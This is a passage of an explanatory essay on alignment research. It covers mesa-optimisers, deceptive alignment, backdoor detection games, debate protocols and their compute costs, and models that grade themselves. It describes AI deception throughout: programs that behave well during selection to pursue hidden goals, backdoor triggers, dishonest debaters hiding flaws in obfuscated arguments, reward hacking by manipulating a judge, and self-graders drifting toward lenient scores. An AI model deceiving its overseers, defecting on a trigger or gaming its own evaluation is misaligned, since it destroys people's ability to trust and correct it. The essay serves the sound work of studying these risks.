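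When Christiano rejoined ARC as its executive director in 2026, he described its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every surprising regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that explaining what a search has found is not much harder than finding it, and he puts the odds of this below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

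## Hidden goals in the programs a search returns

A search compares programs by their scores, and programs with the same score can have different goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares moves is an optimiser, but a bottle cap isn't, even though somebody optimised its shape to keep water in. The paper calls an optimiser found by another optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and its main example comes from evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans pursue other things, and many decide not to have children.

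This splits alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing an objective that captures what the designers want, and the reward-seeking benchmark fails at this. Inner alignment means getting a program that pursues the chosen objective. A hidden goal is a failure of inner alignment. It can occur even if the objective is perfect, and in any program that Opt returns, including the predictive model M.

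### Why the best program may be an optimiser

Everything an n-bit program can do has to fit into n bits. Suppose part of the task is to get through a maze, and the way out passes 100,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of the correct turns takes 100,000 bits. A general method for solving any maze might take 5,000, which frees 95,000 bits for other tasks. Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to show that a preference for short programs can favour optimisers even if the objective tests only a single maze.

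They also give a formula for when it pays to leave the optimisation to the program. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. Opt picks one string out of 2^n, so it has P = n bits to spend. Suppose the environment contains N situations, each of which requires a completely different policy, and it takes f(x) bits to find a program that can do x bits of optimisation by itself in whatever situation it meets. The rest of the budget has to cover all N situations, so each of them gets

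(P − f(x)) / N + x bits.

Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With five situations, a program that does no optimisation of its own gets 200 bits of optimisation per situation, and one that does 50 bits of its own gets 150. With 100 situations, the first gets 10 bits and the second gets 55. The real world contains far more than 100 situations, so on this model a search for capable policies would tend to find optimisers.

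This argument does not establish what the optimiser's goal is. If an objective rewards a program for reaching doors, and all the doors in the test are red, a program that looks for red things scores as well as one that looks for doors. After the test, the program that looks for red things may walk past a blue door to reach a red chair. Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several wrong goals are simpler to write down than the right one. When n is small, this could determine which program the search returns, because a program with a shorter goal has more bits left for planning and may score higher.

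More varied tests would expose the program that looks for red things. They work less well if a program's goal concerns what happens after the test. If such a program can work out that it is being selected, and by what standard, it will do well in the test as a means to its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. For models that training modifies step by step, they add the condition that the model expects the threat of modification to end. This condition holds automatically with Opt, which never modifies a program. The only threat is that Opt returns a different program, and that threat ends once it has chosen.

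Opt also lacks a protection that ordinary training might have. A local search can reach a program only through small changes that mostly improve the score, and a partly built optimiser may be useless. Opt can find the complete optimiser directly. An engineer who trains a network can also save a copy every hour and later check when its behaviour changed, but Opt's users receive only the finished program.

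All of this is theory. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect such programs from more advanced systems, but they were less sure that realistic training would select for them than that a search for the shortest program would.

### Ofer's objection

A reader called Ofer commented on Christiano's post that every solution in which Opt returns a program has to deal with inner optimisers. Ofer thought this would be very hard unless somebody could show that the smallest or fastest program for a task contains none.

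Christiano answered that flaw search would find any bad behaviour that the designers can test for on a given input. He therefore expected inner alignment to be possible in this setting if outer alignment is. He granted that this wasn't obvious, since learning might take longer with an unaligned optimiser inside the program.

Ofer replied that a deceptive program's behaviour on an input depends on whether the designers can test that input and whether they can write an objective that would lead Opt to it. This did not worry Christiano, because the designers have what they want if the program behaves well on every input, and otherwise the search will find an input on which it behaves badly. He added that designers who can't judge behaviour on an input also have an outer alignment problem.

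Ofer then asked what Christiano meant by a test. If he meant a single program that judges behaviour on any input, Ofer doubted that people could write it. If he meant the judgment of human researchers, Ofer didn't see how Opt could use it to find the bad input. Christiano said he meant a program, which he hoped to get from Opt itself.

Christiano is right that a policy can't avoid detection by behaving differently when tested, provided that it is a fixed program and its input contains everything it observes. It then gives the same output for the same input, whether inside the search or outside. It may behave well on inputs that look like tests, but the search also covers inputs that look exactly like the real world. Making the bad behaviour depend on a password wouldn't hide it either. In the discussion under Christiano's *Open question* (2018), a commenter imagined a model that kills everyone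 when it receives a signed edict from the pope. Human testers can't forge a digital signature, but Opt can find one because a program can check signatures quickly.

The disagreement is about whether a good objective can be used to evaluate behaviour on every input. Christiano's remark about outer alignment assumes that it can, but many objectives can't be used this way. For example, ten thousand labelled X-rays are enough to select a diagnostic program, but they don't show whether its diagnosis of a new X-ray is wrong.

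A test supplied by Opt could have a hidden goal too. Suppose the designers ask Opt for the program that agrees best with 10,000 human verdicts on how policies behaved. That program might match every verdict and still pass a policy that seizes control in a situation nobody labelled. To find that flaw with another search, the designers would need a second test to check the first, and if Opt supplied that one, it could have the same problem. Flaw search can deal with hidden goals only if this chain ends in a test that people have some other reason to trust.

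### Small circuits

Ofer's exception refers to *Open question*, in which Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, his term for a program that does the task well only because this serves some other goal. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, so its size limits how much computing it can do. If the smallest circuit can't be a daemon, designers can guard against daemons with almost no extra compute by having their objective subtract points for each gate.

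Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that does a task well is safe. A daemon, meaning a program with hidden goals, uses some of its gates to decide whether to do the task well, and during selection it always decides to. A circuit built to always do the task well would not need those gates, so it would be smaller. This argument supports searching for programs that compute little, rather than short ones. Christiano was fairly convinced that a search for short programs does find daemons if the programs can run for any length of time.

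This intuition is hard to prove. The obvious method is to show how to make any daemon smaller, but its parts may be so scrambled that no efficient procedure can separate the goal from the useful work. One commenter pointed out that the procedure doesn't have to be efficient, because the proof only requires that a smaller circuit exists.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem, using the example of evolution. If the task is to leave many descendants, a small circuit may do best by pursuing food and allies directly, without using gates to work out why they help. It would keep pursuing them in an environment where they no longer help. Christiano's intuition doesn't cover such goals, although they may be easier to detect, because the circuit isn't looking for a chance to defect unnoticed.

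Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the smallest circuit can behave deceptively:

1. For some collection of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average first searches for a policy and then runs it. The tasks might be to classify images on the basis of training examples that come with them.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the circuit's internal search finds a deceptive policy.
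3. One can merge the collection into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. The same circuit is the smallest for the merged task.
4. So there is a task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The argument works because a small search procedure doesn't have to look for small policies. Its weak point is the first premise. A circuit could store an answer for each task instead of learning one, but the store grows with the number of tasks. If each answer takes 1,000 gates and a learning procedure takes a million, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. A commenter suggested that the circuit might instead contain good rules for solving the tasks directly, since the same reasoning that rules out deception should also rule out the search. Hubinger's counterexample was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function,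 where he would be surprised if anything were much faster than a search that moves downhill step by step.

Another commenter observed that the proof never uses the internal search and would still work if any other property replaced deception. The formal part therefore shows only that one can turn a collection of tasks into a single task, and the argument for premises 1 and 2 is informal.

That leaves some hope for objectives that penalise computation. One commenter under *Open question* found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but suggested a way around it. Suppose a search with such a penalty is safe and finds policies as good as those from any other search. Judges who know this will trust forecasts more when they come from circuits that use the same safe search internally. If the judges' verdicts count towards the objective, those circuits will score higher. The commenter thought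 it "totally unclear" whether this could work in practice.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Ofer's doubts about the test would matter less if designers could detect a defection without having to recognise bad behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a problem of this kind. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger and normally on almost everything else. A program with a hidden goal is similar, with a sign that the test is over as its trigger. Christiano and colleagues define a game between an attacker and a defender:

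1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f that answers each input with 0 or 1. The function has to belong to a known class, such as decision trees.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with a probability of 50% each, and has to say which.

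The defender can read the function's description and run it on more random inputs. If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible, because given two functions that differ on one input, either could be the original and the other the backdoored version. The defender gets an input to judge because inspecting the function alone may not be enough. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that Goldwasser and colleagues had already used digital signatures to build backdoors that no efficient procedure can find by inspecting the model.

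A defender with unlimited compute can learn a new function from random samples of the function it received, repeat this many times with fresh samples, and take the most common output of the learned functions on the input. If that differs from the received function's output, the input is probably the trigger. How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's probability of losing is d × ε up to a constant factor, and never more than a half.

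Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million. Each new function learns from about two million samples, which contain no affected input about four times out of five. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in 100, the proof no longer guarantees anything, but ARC argues that ordinary training would then detect the difference and remove the backdoor.

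The same method is efficient for every efficiently learnable class of functions. It needs about 200 × ln(1/δ) votes to keep the probability of losing below δ, or 922 votes when δ is 1%. Opt makes every class of reasonably small programs learnable in this sense, because it can return a program that fits any given list of samples, so its owners could use this defence on a yes-or-no policy. If each vote takes a full-size call, the overhead is about 460, but the same 922 programs can vote on every later input.

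Decision trees allow a defence that takes much less compute. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, that each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and that f and f* differ on at most one input in 2^40. Let a and b be the number of bits checked on the trigger's path in f and f*. The two trees also differ on every input that matches the trigger on all these bits, and such inputs make up at least one in 2^(a+b). So a + b is at least 40, and one of the paths checks at least 20 bits. In the original tree, a random input takes a path that long less than 0.1% of the time, because 1,000 / 2^20 is about 0.00095. The defender can therefore treat any input whose path checks 20 or more bits as the trigger, which takes no more compute than running the tree once.

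Christiano and colleagues prove that, for general circuits, no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour a scrambled one came from. The attacker's f gives answers that look random but follow from a secret key. To make f*, the attacker takes a modified key that works everywhere except at x*, adds the opposite of f's answer at x*, and scrambles the result. The defender can't work out what the answer at x* should have been.

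The theorem doesn't apply to defenders who have Opt. A single call finds an input that produces a given output, so no function is one-way for them. The theorem does apply to people with ordinary computers, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes constructions based on this kind of obfuscation as still far from practical, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to produce one. They think it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since people can't read them.

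*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that the obfuscation barrier disappears if an attacker can tamper only with the training labels. Every backdoor an attacker can plant this way is efficiently learnable. This is little help against hidden goals in the programs Opt returns, because those goals don't have to come from the labels. Many programs may fit the same correct labels, and some of them may have hidden goals.

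For the same reason, the voting defence might fail for a policy that Opt found. The defence's guarantee depends on the trigger being random, but a deceptive program's trigger follows from its own reasoning. ARC warns that newly learned models may have the same problem as the original. If all 922 programs defect on the same input as the policy, the vote is unanimous and the defender doesn't detect the defection.

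ARC is more hopeful about defences that examine how a program reached its answer, as the decision-tree defence does, but has few examples of them. Information about how the program was produced might also help. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the original key would recognise the trigger at once, and ARC suggests that a record of training could play a similar role, but Opt's users have no such record.

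### An imitated researcher and a proof

Another commenter under Christiano's post, Gurkenglas, proposed using Opt to find a language model that imitates a human researcher's thinking, fast enough to work on the alignment problem for us. Another call to Opt would search for a proof that creating this imitation won't lead to a treacherous turn, in which a program behaves well until it can safely stop doing so. Opt is good at finding proofs because a program can check them quickly. The proposal uses only two calls, the same number as the benchmark. But even if it works, the designers would have only a fast imitation of a researcher, which would still have to solve the alignment problem.

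The proof needs an exact definition of a treacherous turn. Gurkenglas compared the model's predictions with those of competing programs, weighted by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The model counts as treacherous if it disagrees with competitors that hold a large enough share of the total weight.

As with the voting defence, this works only if most of the weight belongs to programs without hidden goals, or if those with hidden goals disagree. Gurkenglas hoped that programs with hidden goals would not be numerous and cooperative enough to form a single voting bloc. This is doubtful because shorter programs get more weight (a 10,000-bit program counts as much as 1,024 programs of 10,010 bits), and Christiano expected daemons to turn up in a search for short programs. Programs with different goals might give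 different answers when they defect, and the comparison would then expose them. But if most of them begin in the same way, for example by asking for more computing power, their answers will agree and the model will pass.

Opt may also fail to find a proof, even if the claim is true. The claim concerns the combined weight of an enormous number of programs, and in general nobody can predict what a program will do without running it, so the claim may have no proof short enough for Opt to return.

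## Debate when honesty must be affordable

A proof helps only if somebody can find one that is short enough to check. Debate doesn't need a complete proof, because the judge only has to settle the point on which the two models disagree. Debate is also the most exact test of whether alignment takes only modest extra compute. The toy problem describes the aligned agent in ordinary language, but mathematicians can define a debate's question, judge, rules and players precisely, then ask how much compute an honest player needs to beat a dishonest one. If the honest player needs a million times as much as the dishonest one, training by debate will reward lies unless developers supply the extra compute.

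### Players with unlimited compute

The 2018 result that ideal debaters can settle every question in PSPACE says nothing about this price, because it lets both players compute for as long as they like. Irving and colleagues argue as follows:

1. By a standard theorem, one can write every PSPACE question in the form "is there an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H accepts them all?" Here H is a fast checking program, and the number of statements grows as a fixed power of the question's size.
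2. Alice argues for yes and chooses the statements that follow "there is". Bob argues for no and chooses those that follow "for every".
3. If yes is correct, Alice has an opening that leaves her a winning answer to anything Bob says, and this remains true until the end. If no is correct, Bob can always reply in a way that leaves Alice without one.
4. So with perfect play the side that is right wins, and the judge only has to run H once, on the single line of argument that the players chose.

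Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2^n. Suppose n is 200. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 200 rounds only one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract. But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, and the fastest counting method they cite takes about 2^100 steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* likewise reports a low workload for the judge, not for the debaters.

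*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects to the whole approach. It argues that however capable an AI becomes, it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, so the theory should be about what models can learn. This is a strong objection to using the 2018 result as a guide to practice. It is weaker against the toy problem, which explicitly assumes a box that solves such problems, and against later work on debate, which limits the honest player's compute.

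### What Opt can contribute

Even in a debate with only two statements, finding Alice's best opening takes a nested search, because she has to allow for Bob's best reply. If a single call to Opt could always find perfect play in longer debates, a fast program with an NP oracle could solve every problem in PSPACE, which most complexity theorists consider impossible. Christiano wrote in his post that it wasn't clear whether anything like debate could be done efficiently with only Opt.

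The designers could instead search for an entire debating program. One call finds the program that does best against a fixed opponent, but that program may rely on the opponent's weaknesses, just as always playing paper works only against someone who always plays rock. A second call then finds an opponent that exploits this program, and further calls may keep cycling through programs that each beat the one before.

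Many calls to an NP oracle do help if both sides speak at once. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements to remove any advantage of going first or second, but warned that the game might be noisier or harder to learn. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit one statement and H picks the winner. The class S2P contains the questions for which the side that is right always has a statement that wins against anything the other side could submit. In 2001, Jin-Yi Cai proved that S2P lies in ZPP^NP, so a program with random numbers and an NP oracle can answer all these questions without error, in a time that depends on luck but is short on average.

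With Opt, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Keep a list of Bob's statements, which is empty at first. Alice's survivors are those of her statements that beat everything on the list.
2. Draw a random sample of the survivors. If there are none, Alice has no unbeatable statement, so Bob is right.
3. Ask Opt for a statement of Bob's that beats the whole sample. If there is none, Bob has no unbeatable statement, so Alice is right.
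4. Otherwise, add Bob's statement to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose statements are 40 bits long and each sample contains 50. If one of Bob's statements beats fewer than half of the survivors, it has less than a 1 in 2^50 chance of beating the whole sample. Bob has 2^40 statements, so the chance that any such statement beats the whole sample is below 0.1%. Nearly every round therefore removes at least half of the survivors, and after 41 such rounds none are left. Opt can draw a random survivor in about one call if the objective gives each survivor a scrambled score, so the procedure needs up to about 2,100 calls.

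That is polynomial but not constant, because doubling the length of the statements nearly quadruples the number of calls. If the statements are as long as the benchmark's policies, the overhead is enormous. For 40-bit statements the overhead hardly matters, since the 2,100 searches need only about four million runs of H. A single call could do all the searches, using a string that lists every answer in order and an objective that gives earlier answers more weight, but this would use even more compute because the string would be longer and the objective slower.

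Cai's theorem also doesn't give the designers a way to find a flawless policy. When no flawless policy exists, Bob would need one statement that defeats them all, such as a short list of inputs on which every policy fails at least once. No such list exists if there are a trillion policies and each fails on only one input, different from all the others.

### Arguments that nobody can check cheaply

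Debaters with limited compute face another difficulty, which Beth Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater can't find the mistake in it, even while knowing there is one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A standard test quickly shows that the product of two random 300-digit primes isn't prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the product is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, and Bob has to say which. He can only guess, and Alice then splits the interval he chose into ten more. After about 300 rounds,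 the chance that every interval Bob chose contained a factor is about 1 in 10^300.

Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. She used hardly any compute, but to find the flaw in her argument, an honest Bob would have to solve a problem so hard that people rely on it to protect encrypted messages. Changing the burden of proof doesn't help, because liars win if the judge believes every argument in which Bob can't find the flaw, and honest debaters with long, correct arguments lose if the judge rejects all such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also appeared in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

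Opt's owners could answer this particular argument with a single small call. The objective would score 1 for any number in the range that divides the product, and the call would return a factor. The same method works for any long argument that fails at one step, provided a program can recognise the bad step. It doesn't work if recognising the bad step requires another search, or if the judge is a person whose judgement nobody has managed to write as a program.

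### Writing out the whole argument

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest side to win with limited compute even if its opponent has unlimited compute. They model a task as a computation of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgment. For example, a researcher might ask for a survey of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step might be to judge whether a study has an obvious flaw. The simplest version of the debate has three steps:

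1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong and points out the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

In this form of debate, one debater, Alice, has to show every step of her computation. If she is honest, every step passes. Otherwise the other debater, Bob, can find her mistake by doing the computation himself and comparing. This takes him no longer than doing the task, so Alice can't hide a mistake through obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a computation of T steps, honest debaters need on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. The judge must be able to decide without reading the whole transcript, and the debaters may question separate copies of each other.

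The two debaters together need about twice as much compute as a single run of the same computation, times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of T. This overhead would almost meet Christiano's constant-factor limit if the benchmark also had to do that computation, but the benchmark doesn't have to produce a justification. If the trading company's policy picks a warehouse in a billion steps, and making a case that people could check takes a trillion, two debaters need at least 2,000 times as much compute as the policy. The theorem doesn't limit this ratio.

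Human judgments also vary, and a second protocol allows for this. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is yes, and each debater contributes a random number. The sum of the two numbers decides the result, so neither debater can control it alone. Suppose Alice excludes a caffeine study and says 75% of people would find an obvious flaw in it. If Bob objects, a sample of people judge the study, and Alice loses if the share who find a flaw is too far from 75%.

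The number of steps and human judgments required now depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to the judgments. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the final answer's probability shifts by at most K points. Honest debaters need on the order of K² × T × log T steps, and the judge needs on the order of K² human judgments. Even if K is 1, the published constants require about 20 million judgments of a disputed step. In a computation of a million steps, an honest debater also has to simulate about 80 million judgments at every step. Such constants usually reflect a convenient proof, and a practical debate might need far fewer judgments, but a number that is constant in the theorem could still be too large to be feasible.

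The method also works if Alice must find a plan herself and then defend it, but the theorem doesn't count the compute she needs to find the plan. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and that there is a complete argument that people could check given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that powerful AI systems may do computations that have no such argument of reasonable length.

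### Estimating where the mistake is

Prover-estimator debate keeps the branching arguments of the original version and gives the honest opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, decides where to look for mistakes, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
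2. Alice splits the question into q smaller claims and says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to all the possible combinations of true and false claims.
4. The referee draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
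5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the procedure repeats for d levels with larger and larger rewards.
6. At the last level, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the prime number example, suppose for simplicity that only one of the ten intervals contains a factor. Bob says that each interval has a 10% chance of being that one. If Alice can only guess, she will probably pick an interval without a factor, and Bob's probability for it is wrong by only 0.1. One level further down, his error is 0.01. Alice gets almost no reward for pointing out such small errors, and Bob never had to find a factor.

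Bob can now defeat an honest Alice's correct argument by being slightly pessimistic about many of its claims, so her argument has to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the answer, which gives a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all q of its steps to be correct has a ρ of q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest.

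Their main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below that level, except for a small margin η. If questions are n bits long, this Bob consults Alice's own program at most on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

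times. The first preprint's theorem contained an error because of the way it defined stability, and a version of July 2026 corrects it. Stability affects only how useful the method is, not its safety. If no stable argument exists, the honest Alice may lose, but Bob can still beat a dishonest one.

The formula's value depends on η, which has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. Suppose a question has 1,000 bits and splits into three claims at each of ten levels. Any two of the three are enough to support the conclusion, and all three are true, so ρ is 1.5. To guarantee correct answers 90% of the time, Bob can make about three quadrillion consultations under the formula, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The complete tree has only 59,049 claims at the bottom, so checking them all would take less work. If the other values stay the same, the formula's value falls below the size of the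 tree only when there are well over 100 levels.

This is an upper limit, and an actual estimator might need far less compute. The overhead is guaranteed to be polynomial if the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the question's size, but q has to stay very small because of the 2^(3q) term.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find this Bob, because the proof builds him step by step, correcting his probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. Opt might help, because one call can find the estimator that does best against a fixed Alice if a program can replace the human judge. But the guarantee holds if Alice plays the strategy that does best after Bob has adapted to it, so a search for such an Alice would have to include a search for Bob.

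### A lower limit on the price

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes the need for an estimator. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but now she must say which of them are true. Bob first calculates ρ, which measures how easily a few errors could reverse her conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the next round. A person judges the last claim.

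Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a majority claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob finds a false statement more than a quarter of the time by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false statement could change the conclusion, and Bob would find it only once in 50 tries. The rules don't allow such fragile arguments. Bob never has to know where the mistake is, and the protocol can handle 99 claims at a level, whereas the formula for prover-estimator debate would contain the factor 2^297.

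Each debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Checking the complete tree would mean judging 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. But an honest Alice has to answer up to 495 smaller claims in every debate, or about 2.3 million in total if she doesn't reuse any answers, while the benchmark only answers the original question. The overhead is a constant factor if the number of levels is fixed, and polynomial if it grows with the logarithm of the question's size.

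Better rules could not reduce this by much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if every level has a ρ of at least 4 and all the claims at the bottom are different, Bob and the judge together need at least about 1,000 judgments in this example to be right 99% of the time. This holds even if they can see the entire tree, because Alice can place her false claims where they are least likely to look. In general, they need on the order of ρ^d judgments.

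This result is closer to the impossibility proof that Christiano wanted than the positive results are, but it applies only if the players can consult human judgment but not see how it works. Proof methods that use the code of a computation are much more powerful, but it seems implausible that anyone could apply them to people. If Opt supplied a program that imitates the judge, its code would be available, but the proof would then be about what the program outputs, not what a person would have decided.

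*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that under some conditions one honest model is enough, without training an opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* summarises the conditions as requiring either that the result be robust to errors in a small fraction of the judgments, or that the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The whole computation must also be fixed in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can invent her argument as she goes.

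### Training real debaters

Even if the judge always picks the honest side, a model may need extra capacity to debate well. Irving and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018 and warned that people would be less likely to use debate if it made models weaker. They also gave reasons for hope, including that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think. Other training methods also need auxiliary networks that the finished model doesn't use.

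*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested debate on questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge reached more accurate verdicts when the models had trained by debating copies of themselves. This supports the claim that honest debaters have an advantage on such questions, where they can quote the text and the argument stays short. It isn't evidence about arguments that are too long for either side to check.

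*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model on mathematical problems with a weaker model as the judge. Reward hacking means getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend, here by winning over the judge without solving the problem. Debate reduced reward hacking and kept the judge's performance stable, but it used more compute and model capacity than the baseline without debate. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on verified answers. The paper predicts that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless the designers restrict what they can do.

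The critic in the experiment also often had to work out the answer independently because it couldn't just point to a faulty step. This is the kind of extra work that the theorems try to limit. It is much harder than finding one local error, and it removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

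## What local search adds: oversight by the current model

The models in these debate experiments learned through many small updates, as nearly all trained models do. Opt returns only a finished program, so its users have no earlier version to help them judge it. A local search always has a current model, which is nearly as capable as the next one. Christiano pointed out that designers can use the current model to help define the objective for the next step, so they don't need a separate search for each overseer.

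Wei Dai asked whether this meant that each new agent in iterated amplification would start from the previous agent's weights instead of random ones. Christiano replied that designers don't need separate generations of agents. The current model helps compute a reward, the reward determines a small update, and the updated model helps compute the next reward.

### One training step

Let πₜ be the policy after t steps, and suppose the designers want it to advise the owners of the trading company. One step could go as follows:

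1. The designers draw a question. Half the time it comes from the work itself, such as whether to buy a certain warehouse. Otherwise it is a smaller question that came up when somebody judged an earlier answer, such as how many ships will enter the port next month.
2. πₜ writes several answers.
3. A human judge scores the answers with the help of copies of πₜ, which check the figures and point out weaknesses. The questions that the judge asks these copies become material for later steps.
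4. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the better answers more likely. The result is πₜ₊₁, which takes over both jobs.

The objective at step t is therefore

Uₜ(π) = ½ × (π's score on the task) + ½ × (π's score on the judging subtasks),

where the judge gives both scores with the help of πₜ. The equal shares are Christiano's suggestion. He expected the model to get worse at one half from time to time, since training improves only the weighted total. Opt can't maximise an objective like this in one call, because its users have to write the objective before the search starts, and Uₜ depends on a policy that exists only after t steps.

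### What the judging costs

The mix roughly doubles the length of training. If the benchmark trains on the task for a million steps, an agent that uses half its steps for judging needs two million to get the same practice.

The judge's helpers also take compute. Updating a neural network takes about three times as much as running it once, because the algorithm also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each weight affected the score. One run of a helper therefore costs about a third of a training step. Suppose the judge uses 30 runs, but judges only 1% of the steps, and a small scoring program trained on these verdicts rewards the rest at almost no cost. Judging then adds

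0.01 × 30 × 1/3 = 0.1,

or 10%, and the overhead is about 2.2. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of six months. If the judge scores every step, the overhead is 22 and the delay is nearly two years.

Producing a thousand successive overseers with Opt would take a thousand full-size calls, an overhead of at least 500. The schedule of half-size overseers needs far fewer calls, but a team of smaller policies has to judge a larger one. Each step of local search produces a new overseer the same size as the policy it judges.

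The real overhead could be lower than 2.2 if practice at judging also improves the answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to judge their own solutions also became better at solving problems. But the correct verdicts came from a program with reference solutions, which nobody has for the warehouse. The overhead could also be higher, because one model now has to do two jobs and may need to be larger. Christiano named this as a separate difficulty. The scheme is competitive only if doing both jobs is not much harder than doing the task alone.

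### Models that grade themselves

Dai's main objection was that an update could damage the model's ability to judge. Local search ensures at most that the model gets better at what it is training on. Continuing to train on all the earlier tasks might not help, since performance on them could still decline as designers add new ones. Christiano's answer was the half-and-half mix. If judging is part of the training, damage to it lowers the score, and later steps can repair it.

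This works only if the score falls. But the model helps to compute the score, so a model that has become too lenient may also score its own judging too highly. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Soft-SVeRL*. They gave a small language model prompts with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The same model then checked each requirement, without a human judge, and its reward depended on how many it marked as met.

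Dash and colleagues measured real progress with a test whose requirements an ordinary program can check. The model's score on this test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. They think the model drifted towards saying yes to everything. The model has the same blind spots when it judges answers as when it writes them, and it can raise its reward by relaxing its standards as well as by writing better answers.

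They prevented the collapse by also training the model on examples with known verdicts and on its own recent answers, and by penalising yes votes on answers that had failed overall. With eight votes on every requirement, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps. With a separate judge of 120 billion parameters, it reached 85.0%, but that run lasted 500 steps. With a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, no better than at the start. The runs differ in length and in the number of votes, so they don't show exactly how much a judge gains from learning along with the model.

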